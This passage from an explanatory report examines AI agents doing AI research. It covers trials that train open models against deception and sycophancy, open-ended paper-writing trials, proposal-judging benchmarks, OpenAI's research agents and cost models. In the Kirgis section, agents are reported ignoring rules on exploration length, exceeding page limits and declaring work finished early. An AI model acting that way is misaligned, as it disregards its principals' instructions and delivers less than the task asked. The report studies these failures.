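A later Anthropic project had more success at larger scale. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one H200 GPU.

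The evaluation program scored each method on three to five tests. It measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered on each test, then took the geometric mean of the results. A method that covered 90% of the distance on one test and 10% on another would get √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, rather than the ordinary average of 50%. This discouraged agents from doing well on a single test and neglecting the others. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

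Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the checks and scored above zero. But the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, and the agents' best method was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. At $4 an hour each, five agents cost at most $960 for 48 hours, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

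The best methods kept their benefits on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It tested over 50 solutions, and the best used only about 2,400 training examples. The model trained on them scored 65% on an audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is the best evidence so far that the results of cheap automated research can carry over to a frontier model, though the agent had optimised its data for the same kind of audit. The evidence also comes from post-training, where experiments are cheap because they start from a model someone else paid to train, and it doesn't show that agents could improve pre-training.

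### Questions without an automatic score

Agents have also beaten a human baseline in the NanoGPT speedrun, but that contest, like the trials above, has a number to improve, which many research questions lack. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions without one. They took two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public, gave an agent each paper's central question, and asked the original authors to grade the result. One question was how language models' personalities are structured and how to control them. The other was how a model for tabular data could detect that new data differs from what it has learned to handle.

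Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of AI use and up to $500 of GPU time. With very little technical help, the agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five causes:

- **Poor judgment of quality.** The agents drew conclusions from small artificial or hand-picked datasets, without recognising that this fell far below the standard of a leading conference.
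- **Uncreative responses to problems.** When AI reviewers criticised the design of an experiment, the agents added caveats or narrowed their claims instead of designing a better experiment.
- **Failure to start again.** The agent working on tabular data rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it settled on arguing that no such detector could exist.
- **Poor use of resources.** Both agents left more than half of their AI budget unspent, and one declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline.
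- **Forgotten instructions.** The agents ignored rules about how long to explore, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

A repeat of the tabular-data task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, except that this agent spent all $3,000 in just over two days. It used most of the money to test hypotheses and had little left when it began to scale one up.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to produce a paper whatever they found, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Stronger models have come out since. Still, the habit of rejecting an idea after one weak experiment would hurt the search for better algorithms. Multi-token prediction made the smallest models worse, so an agent with this habit would have rejected it after testing it on them.

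How much this failure matters depends on what share of AI development consists of open questions, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. Muon came out of a contest to improve a single number, the kind of task agents do best, but inventions like it were rare even in that contest.

### How well models choose between ideas

If agents produce far more ideas than anyone can test at scale, somebody has to choose among them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models do this, using 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for safety research that experienced researchers had scored. Claude Fable 5, the best model, preferred the higher-rated proposal 60% of the time. Other researchers would have done so an estimated 77% of the time, and guessing gives 50%.

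Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents, so this kind of judgment doesn't seem to improve automatically with general ability.

The human figure also needs care, because Baig and colleagues kept only judgments in which researchers felt strongly confident after discussing their disagreements, and only pairs with a clear gap in score. Agreement was 53% before the discussions, and the models had no such discussion. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked, so agreement with experts doesn't show that a judgment was right.

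Two other studies compare proposals with something closer to real research. In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a new paper and proposed five inexpensive follow-up experiments. About three in five of the larger models' proposals met the study's standard, but there was no evidence that an agent's favourite was better than the first one it wrote down. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with papers that people published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and general methods as human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers gave their lowest ratings to proposals that resembled no human paper, which suggests that the models were not finding good ideas that people had missed.

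### Agents at work in OpenAI

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. By its account, the agents are in daily use, but people still choose the problems, set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, puts the agents' output at three days of work for every day a human researcher works.

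The agents improved quickly during the year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often the agents finished a task without help.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates in October also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The 25% rate is relevant to methods like PagedAttention, which consist largely of such code.

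This help is expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second post under the same main title, puts the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, gives $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. Renting a machine with eight H100s costs about $290 to $580 a day, so the median researcher's agents cost as much as four to eight of these machines. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, since list prices include a profit margin, but an automated researcher that works this way is no longer cheap compared with a compute-poor group's experiments.

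### An illustrative funnel

Karpathy expects leading companies to let many agents tune small models and then try the best ideas on progressively larger models. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates where the companies would spend the money.

| Stage | Ideas | Cost per idea | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose and test on a small model | 10,000 | $50 | $0.5 million |
| Test on a medium-sized model | 100 | $20,000 | $2 million |
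| Test near frontier scale | 10 | $1 million | $10 million |

At $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation, $20,000 buys 1 to 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and $1 million buys roughly enough compute to train Chinchilla. The two later stages account for $12 million of the company's $12.5 million. If agents produced and tested the 10,000 ideas for free, the company would save only $500,000, or 4%. It would save $6 million if better selection let it halve the number of ideas in the later stages without losing the best ones.

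More ideas could still pay for themselves by raising the quality of the survivors. Suppose the benefits of ideas at frontier scale follow a bell curve, and the company keeps the 100 that do best in the small test. Let the test's accuracy be the chance that it ranks the better of two random ideas higher. The correlation r between test results and real benefits is then:

r = sin(π × (accuracy − 0.5))

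An accuracy of 60% gives r = 0.31. The top 1% of a bell curve averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the 100 ideas selected from 10,000 are on average 0.31 × 2.67, or about 0.8, standard deviations better than a typical idea. The table repeats this calculation for other numbers of ideas and accuracies. The 60% and 77% accuracies come from TASTE and are used for illustration, though TASTE measures judgment of written proposals, not the accuracy of experiments.

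| Ideas | Cost of small tests | 60% accuracy | 70% accuracy | 77% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | $5 million | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Judging ideas more accurately helps far more than having more ideas to choose from. Selecting from 1,000 ideas with 77% accuracy yields better ones than selecting from 100,000 with 60% accuracy, at a hundredth of the cost. The advantage would be smaller if a few ideas, like the Transformer, were far better than the rest.

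A company can sometimes improve accuracy by repeating cheap experiments. If the 60% test is inaccurate only because of random noise, running it four times for each of the 10,000 ideas costs $2 million and raises the survivors' average from 0.8 to 1.5. Spending the same amount on single tests of 40,000 ideas raises it only to 1.0. But if the test is inaccurate because small models respond differently from large ones, repeating it doesn't help. The company then needs larger tests or a better theory of how gains change with scale, like the MIT group's work on Muon.

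### How automated researchers differ from academics

Automated researchers and compute-poor academics both run small experiments, so the academic record is a useful guide to what agents might achieve. But agents differ from academics in ways that make some kinds of method easier for agents to find than other kinds.

An automated researcher's speed helps most when experiments are short. An agent can check in seconds whether an exact method gives the same output as the old program, and it can test an optimizer setting or a fine-tuning objective in minutes. A person who takes a day to think between such runs is the bottleneck. Speed helps less with architectures, because some need long runs before their advantages are clear. The largest model in the original Mamba paper would take 18 days to train on eight H100s, no matter how fast the researcher works.

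The number of agents is almost unlimited, but their ideas are similar. In Chen's trial, 98% of the methods against sycophancy trained the model on its own better answers, and 95% of those against power seeking used preference optimization, mostly DPO. Wen's agents also converged on a few approaches, unless each began with a different direction. If 9,000 of the 10,000 ideas in the funnel were near copies of the other 1,000, the company would pay the cost in the second row of the table for roughly the result in the first row.

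It is less clear how much this sameness hurts. Giving Wen's agents different starting directions made them faster and more successful, but doing the same for Chen's agents didn't help, perhaps because the published literature already contained good methods for their problems. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered new, the winning method did much better in audits of power seeking and worse in audits of sycophancy. The same judge scored the human ideas as no more original than the agents' usual ones.

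Even if automated researchers all have similar ideas, those ideas are probably good enough for exact methods and fine-tuning objectives, where the goal is clear and much of the work is refinement. The lack of variety may hurt architecture research more, because new architectures can draw on distant fields. State-space models, for example, came from control theory, and a thousand copies of one agent might all overlook such a field.

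Agents inside a company can also pass a promising result straight to a larger test. Academics have to publish and hope that somebody with more compute takes an interest, and the ratio of papers to adopted methods suggests that few succeed. Direct access to larger tests matters most for optimizers and architectures, whose value is uncertain until someone tries them at scale. It matters least for exact methods, which a company can adopt after timing a few training steps. The company's compute still limits the number of large tests, so if it has enough for ten, the agents' ideas have to compete for those ten places.

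Agents also don't need to publish. An academic would struggle to make a paper out of 20 changes worth 0.6% each, but these small gains add up and are useful to a developer. This favours work on optimizer settings, training data and combinations of known methods. In the NanoGPT speedrun, ideas borrowed from elsewhere contributed much more than inventions.

If companies keep the results to themselves, agents will have less published work to learn from. In a single comparison by Chen and colleagues, agents given a literature review closed 29.4% of the distance to a perfect score on sycophancy, while agents without one closed 20.7%. Many of the methods the agents used, including DPO, came from published research.

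Finally, an academic's thinking, unlike an agent's, uses no GPUs. In the trials with separate figures for the two, the agents' thinking cost more than their experiments. The experiment costs for Chen's trial are an estimate based on 150 half-hour runs at H100 rental prices.

| Trial | Agents' AI use | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, one type of bad behaviour | Up to $960 | $110 to $225 |
| Kirgis, language-model personalities | $1,130 | $392 |
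| Kirgis, tabular data | $1,235 | $69 |

If the number of chips is fixed, agents like these would use up much of the compute that small experiments need, which lowers any limit on the pace of progress. This overhead is proportionally largest for exact methods and small fine-tuning runs, where each test costs a few dollars or less. Spending $1,000 on agent reasoning before a $1 million test of an architecture or optimizer adds 0.1% to the cost, and it pays for itself if it prevents one such test in a thousand from being wasted.
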